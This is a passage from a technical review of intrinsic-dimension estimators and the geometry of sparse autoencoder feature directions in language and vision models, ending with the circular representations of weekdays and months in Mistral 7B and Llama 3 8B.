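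Ong and colleagues ran a similar test with a six-dimensional sphere in 11 dimensions. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in all directions, the Levina–Bickel estimate rose from 5.9 to 8.0, the TwoNN estimate from 5.9 to 10.2, and the estimate from their own method, L2N2, from 6.1 to 8.5. This is weak evidence that L2N2 resists noise better than TwoNN, because both use the same distance ratios and Ong and colleagues took the figures for other methods from the survey by Binnie and colleagues, who may have set the noise differently.

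Near-duplicates, by contrast, lower the estimate. Suppose that 5% of the points in a 10-dimensional set each have a near-duplicate 1,000 times closer than their next neighbour. For these points, ln μ is 6.9 instead of about 0.1. This raises the average of ln μ from 0.1 to 0.44, so the maximum-likelihood estimate falls from 10 to 2.3. Leaving out the largest 10% of ratios would remove most of this error, but not if 20% of the points had near-duplicates. Feature splitting could produce such near-duplicates among an SAE's decoder directions.

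Uneven density affects TwoNN less than it affects the correlation dimension. TwoNN needs the density to be constant only out to each point's second-nearest neighbour. The correlation dimension is computed from all pairs of points, and most of the close pairs come from dense regions.

Even with perfect data, the estimated dimension can depend on scale. A long, narrow strip of paper is two-dimensional at distances below its width and nearly one-dimensional at distances far above it. Both answers are correct, so an estimate means little without the distance at which it applies. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, generalised TwoNN to ratios of distances to farther neighbours, such as the eighth and the fourth. Their estimator, GRIDE, can estimate the dimension at different scales, and they report that it is more robust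 to noise. But using distant neighbours can give poor estimates on a manifold that bends back towards itself. Ong and colleagues found that such ratios did badly on a one-dimensional helix, probably because a point's eighth neighbour could lie on a different turn.

### How far estimators disagree

Ong and colleagues compared L2N2 with 14 other estimators on 24 synthetic manifolds, with dimensions from 1 to 70. The table gives some of the estimators' average errors as percentages of the true dimension.

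| Estimator | 625 points | 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| L2N2 | 13.0 | 9.3 |
| GRIDE | 13.9 | 10.1 |
| TwoNN | 13.5 | 10.2 |
| Levina–Bickel | 22.3 | 11.7 |
| Local PCA | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Correlation dimension | 26.3 | 19.1 |
| FisherS | 40.9 | 42.3 |
| Conical dimension | 53.9 | 43.8 |

FisherS estimates the dimension from how easily a hyperplane separates one point from the rest. The conical dimension is the dimension of the smallest subspace that lies within 45 degrees of the direction to every neighbour. Neither estimate improved much with eight times as many points. The other errors in the table would probably be larger on real data, because all the methods except L2N2 had settings tuned on these same manifolds. Binnie and colleagues found that such tuning often overfits, so settings that work well on one manifold fail on another.

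For real data there is usually no true value to compare an estimate with. A standard example is MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 13.4 for the digit 2, from a plateau in the estimate at 300 to 500 images. Ong and colleagues used all the available images of each digit and got estimates between 13 and 31 from TwoNN, GRIDE, Levina–Bickel and L2N2. L2N2 consistently gave higher estimates than TwoNN and GRIDE.

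To find out whether the TwoNN or the L2N2 estimate was closer, Ong and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders, networks that compress each image into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was about 21% higher when the layer's width was set to the TwoNN estimate than when it was set to the L2N2 estimate, and widening the layer further did not help. They take this as strong evidence for L2N2, but the test favours high estimates. An autoencoder needs two numbers to encode a circle without a break, even though a circle is one-dimensional. A lower estimate could therefore be right even if a wider layer reconstructs the images better.

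Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, derived a new measure from the same ratios by applying TwoNN to a Gaussian cloud with a different spread along each axis. He also listed properties that any sensible estimator should have on such clouds, including that it never exceeds the number of axes and that it returns m when m axes have equal spread and the rest have none. TwoNN can break the first condition, as its estimate of 22.16 for a 20-dimensional cloud shows. But a Gaussian cloud is flat, so its intrinsic dimension always equals its span dimension. Having these properties therefore does not show that a measure would return 1 for a circle.

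### When there is no manifold

All these estimators return a number whether or not the points lie near a manifold. For example, if half the points lie on a line and half on a plane, the average of ln μ is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and TwoNN returns its reciprocal, 1.33. A reader couldn't tell from this estimate that the points came from two different objects.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the assumption directly on token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a language model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary before its first layer. They used four open models: GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They could not use the test of Fefferman and colleagues, because it leaves key constants unspecified. Instead they counted the tokens within a distance r of each token and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm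 of r. Near any point of a manifold, this plot should be a straight line with slope d, at least for distances below the reach. For each token, they tested the null hypothesis that the slope is constant, using a significance level of 0.001.

A more permissive null hypothesis allowed the set to be a fibre bundle, a generalisation that covers cases such as the strip of paper. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall as r grows, as it does when r passes the strip's width, but it cannot rise.

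| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle | Median dimension, small radii | Median dimension, large radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The number of rejections is weak evidence by itself, because about 50 of GPT-2's tokens and 32 of Llemma's would fail an uncorrected test at the 0.001 level by chance. The smallest p-values are better evidence. They range from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral to 5 × 10⁻⁹ for Llemma, and Robinson and colleagues say they account for multiple testing. Even if they were uncorrected, multiplying each by the vocabulary size would leave it at about 0.01 or less. So every model probably has some irregular tokens, but the test detected no irregularity at over 99.8% of tokens. This isn't evidence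 for a manifold either, since the test may have lacked the power to detect irregularities.

Rejecting a manifold also depends on its reach, because a change of slope is evidence against a manifold only at distances below the reach. Robinson and colleagues chose their distance limit by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than that limit, a sharply curved manifold could still fit. Their result therefore rules out only manifolds above a certain reach, which is weaker than the paper's title suggests. They also argue that the local dimension varies too much across tokens for the whole set to be one manifold. The estimates do vary widely. At small radii, they are 20 or less for a quarter of GPT-2's tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. Some of this variation may come from the errors described above, which would be severe in hundreds of dimensions.

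The median dimension depends heavily on scale. For GPT-2's embeddings it is 389 or 14, depending on the distance, and for Llemma's it is 11 or the full width of the model. These results are for single tokens without context, so they do not carry over to activations in later layers or to decoder directions. The method works on any set of points, however, so it could be applied to those too.

### Calibrating an estimate

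The best protection against these biases is to run the same estimator on synthetic points of known dimension, and L2N2 has this step built in. It averages −ln(ln μ) over all points. Ong and colleagues prove that this average approaches ln d + 0.577 as the number of points grows, for any distribution on a smooth manifold whose density stays between two positive limits. They replace this theoretical formula with a ln d + b, and fit a and b on Gaussian clouds of known dimension that have as many points as the real data. The Levina–Bickel estimator has a similar convergence guarantee, so the proof alone cannot explain why L2N2 does better on finite samples. Ong and colleagues suggest that the second logarithm reduces the effect of extreme ratios.

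The correction can be large. For 2,500 points and dimensions from 10 to 40, the fitted a was 0.76 and b was 1.11, instead of 1 and 0.577. These values imply that, without the correction, the estimate for a 40-dimensional Gaussian cloud would be about 28. With 500,000 points, it would still be only 33.

The same procedure works for any estimator. One generates synthetic point clouds of several known dimensions, each with the same number of points as the real data and the same treatment, such as scaling every vector to length one. Running the estimator many times on each gives a curve of output against true dimension, with error bars. One can then look up which true dimension on the curve matches the estimate for the real data. The synthetic points should also have the same noise as the real ones, as far as it is known. The result still depends on the shape of the cloud, because a sphere, a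 cube and a Gaussian cloud of the same dimension have different edges and curvature. If they give different answers, the estimate should be reported as a range.

Calibration matters most when there are few points in a high-dimensional space, as with decoder directions. Among 16,000 random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, cosine similarities follow nearly a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/48, so a vector's most similar neighbour has a similarity of about 3.8/48, or 0.08. That neighbour is at a distance of 1.36, compared with 1.41 for an average pair. Around this distance, the expected number of neighbours within a distance r grows roughly as r³⁶⁰, so TwoNN would return about 360, even though the vectors have no structure and come from a 2,303-dimensional sphere. An estimate of 300 for real decoder directions would therefore be only slightly below the value for random ones.

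A stricter comparison uses random vectors with the same covariance as the real vectors, and therefore the same eigenvalues and participation ratio. If the TwoNN estimate is much lower for the real vectors than for the random ones, unequal variance along different axes cannot explain the difference. Curvature could explain it, but so could clusters or near-duplicates.

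## The shape of the whole set of feature directions

Direct measurements of the decoder directions give little support to the cloud claim, which says that these directions lie near a low-dimensional manifold. A simple argument for the claim rests on two premises, both uncertain. The first is that the activations lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and the second is that every decoder direction points towards some activation, as the proximity claim requires. If both premises hold, the cloud claim follows, leaving lengths aside.

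### The dimension of the activations

Joshi and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each layer of 28 open language models. They used only the activation at the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question or complete a short template task such as arithmetic. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, although each activation had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and the range was similar for small and large models.

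They also measured the dimension of the output of each layer's MLP, the component that processes every position separately and adds its result to the activation. This dimension typically rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle layers and then fell. On multiple-choice questions, the peak tended to come at or just before the layer where the correct answer became readable from the activations. The dimension of the activations themselves changed more gradually. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the activations' dimension in the last layer.

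These estimates probably understate the dimension of activations in general, because the last tokens of similar prompts differ much less than the tokens of ordinary text, which vary in wording, grammar and topic. Similarly, Fel and Wang found that in vision models a few principal components capture most of the variation among the patches of a single image, but the patches of different images may not share those components. An SAE learns from activations at every position in varied data, so an estimate from one position in a few kinds of prompt is weak evidence about the set the SAE's directions might lie near.

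A few dozen discrete concepts of variable strength would also be enough to produce a dimension of 5 to 37, without any curved manifolds.

### An uneven cloud

Li and colleagues compared the decoder directions of SAEs for Gemma-2-2b with an isotropic Gaussian cloud. They sorted the eigenvalues of the directions' covariance matrix and plotted them against rank on logarithmic axes. An isotropic cloud would give a nearly flat line, but the SAE eigenvalues fell roughly as a power law. Over the 100 largest eigenvalues, the slope was −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. They suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer components.

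A slope of −0.47 is gentle. As an illustration, suppose the i-th eigenvalue is exactly proportional to i^(−0.47). The first eigenvalue is then 8.7 times the hundredth, so the cloud is about three times as wide along its first axis as along its hundredth. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σ i^(−0.47))² / Σ i^(−0.94)

The participation ratio is about 70 for the first 100 components. If the same law continued through all 2,304 components, the ratio would be about 1,220, and it would take about 1,890 components to reach 90% of the variance. An isotropic cloud of 16,384 points would have a participation ratio of about 2,020. The extrapolated figures are only a guide, because the smallest eigenvalues drop off abruptly, which Li and colleagues attribute to limited data.

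The directions therefore seem to extend through most of the space, though they are spread more widely along some axes than others. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the cloud claim, in which they lie near a flat subspace of a few dimensions. But a low-dimensional manifold that curves through a thousand dimensions could have the same spectrum.

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly the directions cluster, after reducing them to their 100 largest principal components. They estimated the entropy H of the resulting point cloud from the distance between each point and its k-th nearest neighbour. Tightly clustered points have short distances and therefore low entropy. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance, so the difference H_Gauss − H reflects structure that the covariance leaves out. They call this difference the clustering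 entropy.

The published account of this measurement has two errors or inconsistencies. The entropy of a d-dimensional Gaussian whose covariance has eigenvalues λᵢ is

H_Gauss = (d/2)(1 + ln 2π) + ½ Σ ln λᵢ

but the formula in the paper has no ½ before the sum. For unit vectors with the power-law spectrum above, leaving it out would make H_Gauss too low by about 320, and the error would differ from layer to layer. It may be only a misprint. If the same formula is in the code, however, the comparison between layers is unreliable.

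The other problem is that the paper describes the directions in the middle layers as strongly clustered but reports lower clustering entropy there. By the paper's definition, stronger clustering should make the clustering entropy higher. Both statements could be true if the plotted quantity were H itself. The published results therefore cannot establish which layers have the most clustered directions. A better baseline would be a random sample from the matching Gaussian, measured with the same nearest-neighbour method, because that method is biased in 100 dimensions.

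### Local estimates for the directions

An intrinsic-dimension estimator might detect a curved manifold, which a spectrum cannot. Direct estimates for decoder directions are rare. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the Levina–Bickel estimator, with 10 neighbours, to SAEs for GPT-2-small and Gemma-2-2b. They separated single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants, from the rest. The table gives their estimates for the rest, about 99% of the features in each layer. The last column is a rough calculation of what the same estimator would return for the same number of random directions in a space of the same width.

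| SAE | Estimated dimension | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small, first layer | 118 | 190 |
| GPT-2-small, middle layers | 398 | 190 |
| GPT-2-small, last layer | 422 | 190 |
| Gemma-2-2b, first layer | 180 | 330 |
| Gemma-2-2b, middle layers | 499 | 330 |
| Gemma-2-2b, last layer | 512 | 330 |

In the first layer, the estimates are well below the random values. A manifold of over 100 dimensions could explain this, but so could clusters or near-duplicates. In the middle and last layers, the estimates are above the random values, so they don't support the claim that the whole set of feature directions lies near a low-dimensional manifold.

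The high estimates are also puzzling because they would mean that a direction's ten nearest neighbours are more nearly equidistant than chance would make them, whereas feature splitting should make them less so. If only 10% of the features had a nearest neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.5 and a tenth neighbour with a similarity of 0.2, that alone would keep the estimate below about 383, even if each feature's other neighbours were all as far away as its tenth. Michaud and colleagues found that nearest neighbours in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b are substantially more similar than random directions would be, although few are extremely similar. This finding is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 499, which therefore needs an independent check.

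The estimated dimension of single-token features in GPT-2-small's first layer was 60. Cho and colleagues conclude that these features occupy a lower-dimensional manifold than the rest. Part of the gap comes from the size of the groups, since the layer has 331 single-token features and the estimate for 331 random directions would be only about 130. The gap also depends on how a single-token feature is defined. The other features had about twice the dimension of single-token features under the main definition, 15 times under one that also included fragments of words, and 18 times under a stricter one. Cho and colleagues also report a dimension of 31 for single-token features in GPT-2-small's last layer, although their own count lists none there.

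### Which random directions make a fair comparison

The feature directions of almost any trained SAE will differ from isotropic random directions, because the SAE's training data are not isotropic. Rejecting that null model is therefore only a first step. Each stricter null model keeps one ordinary property of the learned directions and removes the rest.

One of them is the Gaussian cloud from the previous section, which has the same covariance as the decoder directions. When the cloud's mean is small, the cosine similarity of two vectors from it has a standard deviation of about 1/√PR. With the illustrative participation ratio of 1,220, this is 0.029, compared with 0.021 for isotropic directions. A vector's nearest neighbour among 16,000 would have a similarity of about 0.11 instead of 0.08. Unequal variance therefore explains only slightly closer neighbours, and nearest-neighbour similarities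 that are typically far above 0.11 would be evidence of clustering.

A different null model uses the covariance of the activations to test whether the SAE's directions are unevenly spread simply because the activations are. Fel and Wang propose an explanation of this kind for DINOv2, a version of the image model DINO. They compared an SAE's 32,000 directions with random ones and with directions placed as far apart as possible. The SAE's directions had more highly similar pairs than either comparison set, and their spectrum decayed more steeply. The axes along which activations vary most dominate squared reconstruction error, as Fel and Wang point out, so minimizing that error can concentrate features there even without a manifold.

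Measurements across layers fit this explanation. For each layer of GPT-2-small, Cho and colleagues found the 50 axes along which the feature directions spread most, then measured their overlap with the next layer's axes on a scale from 0 to 1. Random subspaces of this size would have an overlap of about 0.22. The overlap was 0.26 between the first two layers but averaged above 0.9 between later ones. Such high overlap between SAEs for different layers would be unlikely unless the model itself determined these axes.

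Inheritance may not be the whole explanation, though. Li and colleagues report that the eigenvalues of the decoder directions fall more steeply than those of the activations, whereas simple inheritance would give similar slopes. The best test would be to generate Gaussian activations with the same covariance as the real ones, train an identical SAE on them, and measure the directions it learns. This null model would also include any unevenness that training adds.

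One could also build a null model from the activations by picking 16,384 at random, subtracting the SAE's offset b and scaling each to length one. These points keep whatever manifold the activations have. If they matched the decoder directions in dimension and clustering, the cloud's shape would come from the activations and not from the SAE, but the match would not establish whether that shape is a manifold.

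The last candidate deals with feature splitting by replacing each group of nearly parallel directions with their average and repeating the measurement. If a low estimate disappears, near-duplicates may have caused it. But merging would also erase a real manifold that many features tile. For example, it would collapse 24 evenly spaced directions around a circle into one or a few points. The result is therefore informative only if the low estimate remains after merging.

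All these comparisons should exclude features that never activate. Michaud and colleagues speculate that some of these features helped tile a manifold during training, but lay too close to another feature and stopped activating.

### Features that fire together

A set of feature directions can be high-dimensional and still have informative structure. Li and colleagues asked whether features that are active in the same texts also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and its layer-12 SAE, and counted two features as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. From these counts they computed the phi coefficient of each pair (the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables), and they used it, without any information about directions, to divide the features into groups they call lobes.

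With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English part split roughly into short messages and dialogue on one side and scientific papers on the other. Li and colleagues then tested in two ways whether the lobes also occupied different regions of activation space:

- They clustered the features again, this time by cosine similarity, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for randomly shuffled labels.
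- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. Its accuracy on held-out features was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

These figures clearly rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. For example, 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs. If the pairs were independent, a correlation of only 0.08 between co-occurrence and similarity would be about 950 standard deviations from zero.

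Fel and Wang measured the strength directly in DINOv2 and found a correlation of 0.28 between how much two features are active together and how similar their directions are. Co-activation therefore explains about 8% of the variance in similarity. They also suggest that some of this correlation may be automatic. For any reconstruction,

‖Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² = Σ fᵢ² + Σ fᵢfⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different features. The left side is roughly the squared length of the activation (ignoring the offset), so the right side has to be positive. But the first sum on the right, in which each feature is paired with itself, is positive anyway. The identity therefore doesn't guarantee that different features active together have similar directions, and the result of Li and colleagues is probably more than an artefact.

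The lobes show that features for similar kinds of text have related directions. A finite set of discrete topics would produce the same pattern, so the lobes are not evidence for a manifold or a low dimension.

Li and colleagues also searched for a more precise arrangement, in which four concepts form a parallelogram. For example, if the step from Austria to Vienna equals the step from Switzerland to Bern, one vector represents "capital of" for both countries. If the two steps are parallel but differ in length, the four points form a trapezoid. They computed the differences between pairs of decoder directions and clustered them, expecting one cluster for each relation, but found mostly noise.

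To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's activations for pairs of words with known relations. These also usually formed shapes far from parallelograms. The largest component of the differences in layer 0 mainly reflected word length, which is unrelated to meaning. They then used linear discriminant analysis, a method that finds the axes along which labelled groups differ most relative to the variation within each group. After projecting the activations onto these axes, they saw much clearer parallelograms and trapezoids.

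This result concerns activations, and the search among decoder directions still found mostly noise. The method also uses the relation labels, and it can separate even arbitrary groups when there are more dimensions than word pairs. The clearer shapes are therefore convincing only for word pairs that were not used to choose the axes. Even perfect parallelograms would not support the claim that the whole set of feature directions lies near a low-dimensional manifold, because they follow from adding vectors and can occur in any number of dimensions.

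### How close the directions are to activations

The proximity claim has an exact condition in the simple case where the active directions are perpendicular and the reconstruction is perfect. The cosine similarity between x − b and dᵢ is then

fᵢ / √(f₁² + f₂² + … + fₘ²)

It exceeds 0.9 only if feature i accounts for more than 81% of the activation's squared length, so the claim can hold only for features that sometimes account for that much of an activation.

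This is most likely in early layers, where activations are still close to token embeddings. Cho and colleagues found that the decoder directions of single-token features had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with their token's embedding. Other features averaged 0.39 with the embedding of the token that activated them most. Both figures are far above chance, but a similarity of 0.67 is still an angle of 48 degrees, and the match weakened in deeper layers.

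Some researchers have made proximity part of the SAE's design. In the archetypal SAE, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, introduced for vision models, every feature's direction is a weighted average of real activations:

dᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + … + wᵢₙaₙ

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all averages with such weights is the convex hull of the activations, the smallest convex region that contains them. Learning a separate weight for each of hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduced the activations to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version adds a small correction vector to each direction, which lets the direction move slightly outside the hull of the centres.

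The table compares this relaxed version with ordinary SAEs on DINOv2, each with 2,000 features. Stability is the average cosine similarity between matched directions from two training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The distance score is lower when directions are closer to real activations.

| SAE | Variance explained | Stability | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
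| K largest strengths | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The archetypal SAE reconstructs activations almost as well as the best ordinary SAEs, although its directions are far closer to the data. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't determine where the directions lie. Ordinary training lets them move away from the activations, and in this model they do. So we can't assume that an SAE's directions lie near the data unless it was trained to keep them there.

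The low stability of ordinary SAEs also matters for the cloud claim. If separate runs place many features differently, a measurement of one SAE's cloud may partly reflect its random initialization, so the measurement should be repeated over several runs. An SAE can tile a circle equally well from any starting angle, so features on a manifold would naturally vary somewhat between runs. These shifts are much too small to explain an average of 0.54, because two sets of 24 evenly spaced directions around the same circle can always be matched to within 7.5 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.99.

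Fel and colleagues regard distance from the data as a defect, because a direction unrelated to real activations may not correspond to anything the model uses. As evidence, they compared SAE directions with the directions that image classifiers use to recognise each class. With 32,000 features, the average best match was 0.17 for an ordinary SAE and 0.56 for the best archetypal one in ConvNeXt, and 0.29 and 0.50 in ViT. This suggests that ordinary SAEs miss directions that matter to these models. But a large distance from the data isn't enough to show that a particular feature is wrong. If features are in superposition, each activation is a sum of many contributions, so a correct direction can be far from every activation.

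Lying in the convex hull is also a weaker condition than lying on a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* notes that the average of two points on a curved manifold generally lies off it. For example, the average of two opposite points on a circle is its centre. The low distance score is therefore better evidence of proximity than the hull constraint is. Fel and colleagues tested only vision models, so ordinary SAEs for language models may behave differently.

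### Whether the placement needs an explanation

The evidence so far gives little reason to believe that the feature directions form a single low-dimensional cloud, but it also rules out random placement. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 Apollo Research post by J. Mendel, argues that the theory behind SAEs has a serious gap because it does not explain this placement. Mendel's test of understanding is whether someone could rebuild an equivalent activation space from an explanation alone. A typical explanation would list the features, describe when each is active, and add that their directions are nearly perpendicular but otherwise arbitrary. Mendel claims that a space rebuilt this way would be less useful to the model, even if every feature were described perfectly, because the placement of the directions carries information. Adding the decoder matrix to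 the explanation would not help, since nobody understands what its numbers mean.

The information must lie in the directions' relative placement, because rotating the whole activation space, and the model's weights to match, would not change the model's behaviour. So we need to explain the table of all dot products dᵢ · dⱼ. A low-dimensional cloud would have been most valuable here. The decoder matrix of an SAE with 16,384 features and 2,304 dimensions has about 38 million numbers. If the directions lay on a 10-dimensional manifold, we could locate all of them with about 164,000 coordinates and a description of the manifold.

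Mendel's evidence includes feature splitting and the rich neighbourhoods that appear in two-dimensional maps of feature directions. He argues that such maps should look like a random mess if placement is unimportant. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a random mess is again what the isotropic null model predicts. Resemblances between discrete concepts, or the similar effects on the output that Bricken and colleagues proposed, could explain many of these neighbourhoods without a new theory.

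A defender of superposition could also reply that correlations between features determine their placement. Mendel anticipates this reply but doubts that a huge correlation matrix counts as an explanation. Fel and Wang give another reason for doubt, since they found that co-activation explained only about 8% of the variance in similarity. But that figure comes from an archetypal SAE for a vision model, and a better measure of co-occurrence might explain more.

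Mendel considers three possible outcomes. There may be no general theory, only a separate explanation for each circle or cluster. A new theory of how features are placed might supplement superposition. Or a different theory might replace superposition and explain the success of SAEs as a side effect. To illustrate the last option, he imagines a space in which distance represents difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would be close to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about other boats. A clustering method would find both groups, but they would be consequences of the space's structure, not its basic parts, and the same might be true of SAE features.

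Mendel's best evidence is the circle that Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week. Superposition does not explain why the days appear in order around the circle, though it would be unremarkable for them to have similar directions or share a subspace. Mendel suspects that such arrangements are common and that researchers noticed circles first because a circle fits in a plane and is easy to see.

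## Groups of features that trace a circle or a curve

Researchers have found a few groups of features that cover a manifold, and in the best-studied cases they also changed a model's output by moving an activation along it. These cases are the main evidence for the group claim. They include the weekday circle that Mendel cites and a curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, uses to count the characters in a line of text.

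### When a plane is more than two lines

Data that fill a plane may come from two unrelated one-dimensional concepts, so Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible multidimensional concepts. Let f be the vector that a concept contributes to an activation. Rotate and shift f, then split its coordinates into two blocks, a and b. The concept is reducible if some rotation and shift makes it either separable, meaning that a and b are independent, or a mixture, meaning that b is exactly zero on some inputs and the other inputs form a separate set.

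A Gaussian cloud fails the test because it is always separable. Rotating it so that its longest and shortest axes line up with the coordinates makes those coordinates independent. A one-hot code also fails, because it is a mixture. It gives each possible value its own coordinate, which is 1 for that value and 0 for all others, so any single coordinate is zero on most inputs.

Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned both into matters of degree:

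S = min I(a; b), over all rotations

M = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ), over all v and c

The separability index S is the smallest mutual information between the two parts, which measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. S is 0 for a Gaussian. The mixture index M is the largest share of the data that fits inside a thin, straight band. The vector v sets the band's direction, c sets its position, and ε sets its width relative to the typical distance of the data from the band's centre line. With ε = 0.1, M is about 0.08 for a Gaussian and 0.86 for a one-hot code with seven equally common values. A truly two-dimensional concept should have a high S and a low M.

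A thin, evenly filled circle has an M of about 0.22, because a band along its edge contains a short arc. Seven exact points at the corners of a heptagon score almost as low, at 0.29, since no straight line passes through more than two of them. Seven tight clusters scattered over the plane in no particular order might have a similar M. Their S would also be high, because one coordinate would usually identify the cluster and therefore the other coordinate. The two indices can be used to rule out a plane that splits into simpler parts, but not to show that the points form a circle or follow an order. Under the strict definition, seven exact points are reducible, because any two of them lie on a line and so form a one-dimensional part.

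### Searching GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

The search for irreducible concepts used no labels. It had three steps:

1. Cluster the SAE's decoder directions by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild many activations from the features in one cluster alone, skipping any activation on which none of them is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt points, then inspect the plots or compute the two indices.

On synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, this procedure recovered both circles almost exactly. Engels and colleagues applied it to layer 7 of GPT-2-small, using a public SAE with about 25,000 features. They divided the features into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 of the clusters. The days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one cluster, the months in another, and the years of the 20th century in a third. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components.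 The first component reflected how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

They trained their own SAEs on Mistral 7B, an open model whose activations each have 4,096 numbers. The SAE for layer 8 had 65,536 features, which made the same clustering method impractical. Instead, they linked each feature's direction to its two most similar neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 features. They inspected about 2,000 of these and again found circles for days and months, but no other clear cases. Mistral's circles also had points between the named days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

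The two indices helped narrow the search. In GPT-2, the clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by the product of S and 1 − M, but a different way of combining the indices put months at 105th. Engels and colleagues were unsure whether they had failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring clusters.

Five circles from about 2,500 inspected clusters is a low yield. Engels and colleagues suggested that there may be few such concepts, that most may need more than two dimensions, or that the clustering may miss them. The last explanation is plausible because, in Mistral, the 0.5 threshold removed links between directions more than 60 degrees apart. The clustering would therefore not have grouped five features spaced evenly around a circle centered on the origin, since neighboring features would be 72 degrees apart. This makes the yield a poor estimate of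 how common feature manifolds are.

### Changing the day

A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts combined every starting day or month with every interval of up to 7 days or 12 months. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
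|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but it did no better than guessing at arithmetic with them, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic. The experiments on how models use the circles therefore had to rely on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

Engels and colleagues took the activations at the token for the starting day and reduced them to five principal components. They then fitted a linear map, which they call a circular probe, from these components to a point on a unit circle:

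(cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7) for day j

To change the day, they moved the activation from its position on this circle to the position of another day. They set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts, so that the model could not recover the original day from elsewhere in the activation. The rest of the model then ran as usual. They measured the result in logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. They made 294 such changes for days and 1,584 for months.

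In early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

This experiment is good evidence that a two-dimensional plane can encode the day of the week, but weaker evidence for a circle. Once their mean is subtracted, seven points span at most six dimensions, so if all five components separated the days, a linear map could bring almost any arrangement of them close to an ordered circle. This is harder to do with the months, because twelve points can span eleven dimensions. In many layers, plots of the top two components also showed the days or months in a circle without a fitted probe, which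 strengthens the evidence for a circle.

A further experiment on Mistral largely avoids the problem. Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention at layer 8 in the plane they had found by clustering SAE features. An invertible linear map within a plane cannot change the order of points around a circle except by reversing it, so the order must already have been there. After the intervention, the new answer's logit was on average 2.01 higher than the original answer's, which corresponds to the new answer being about 7 times as likely. The circular probe fitted directly to layer 8 did slightly better, with a difference of 2.58, or about 13 times as likely.

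The SAE's plane was also more robust. Using it to intervene at layer 6 put the new answer ahead by 2.32, whereas the circular probe from layer 8 failed there, with a difference of only 0.029 between the two answers. This suggests that the SAE found a plane the model uses across layers, while the probe partly adapted to details of one layer.

Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's layer-5 activations to about 2,000 positions in the plane, from the centre to twice the circle's radius. They concluded from the model's answers that the angle encodes the day. The model may also represent the answer on a circle. They used linear regression to remove everything in the layer-25 activations that depended separately on the starting day or the interval. The two largest components of the remainder formed a clear circle, ordered by the correct answer. They suggest that the model may be adding angles,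 as small networks trained on modular arithmetic do. If so, the calculation would depend on the circle, whereas a model that had memorised the answers would not need one. But the regression doesn't establish which algorithm the model uses.

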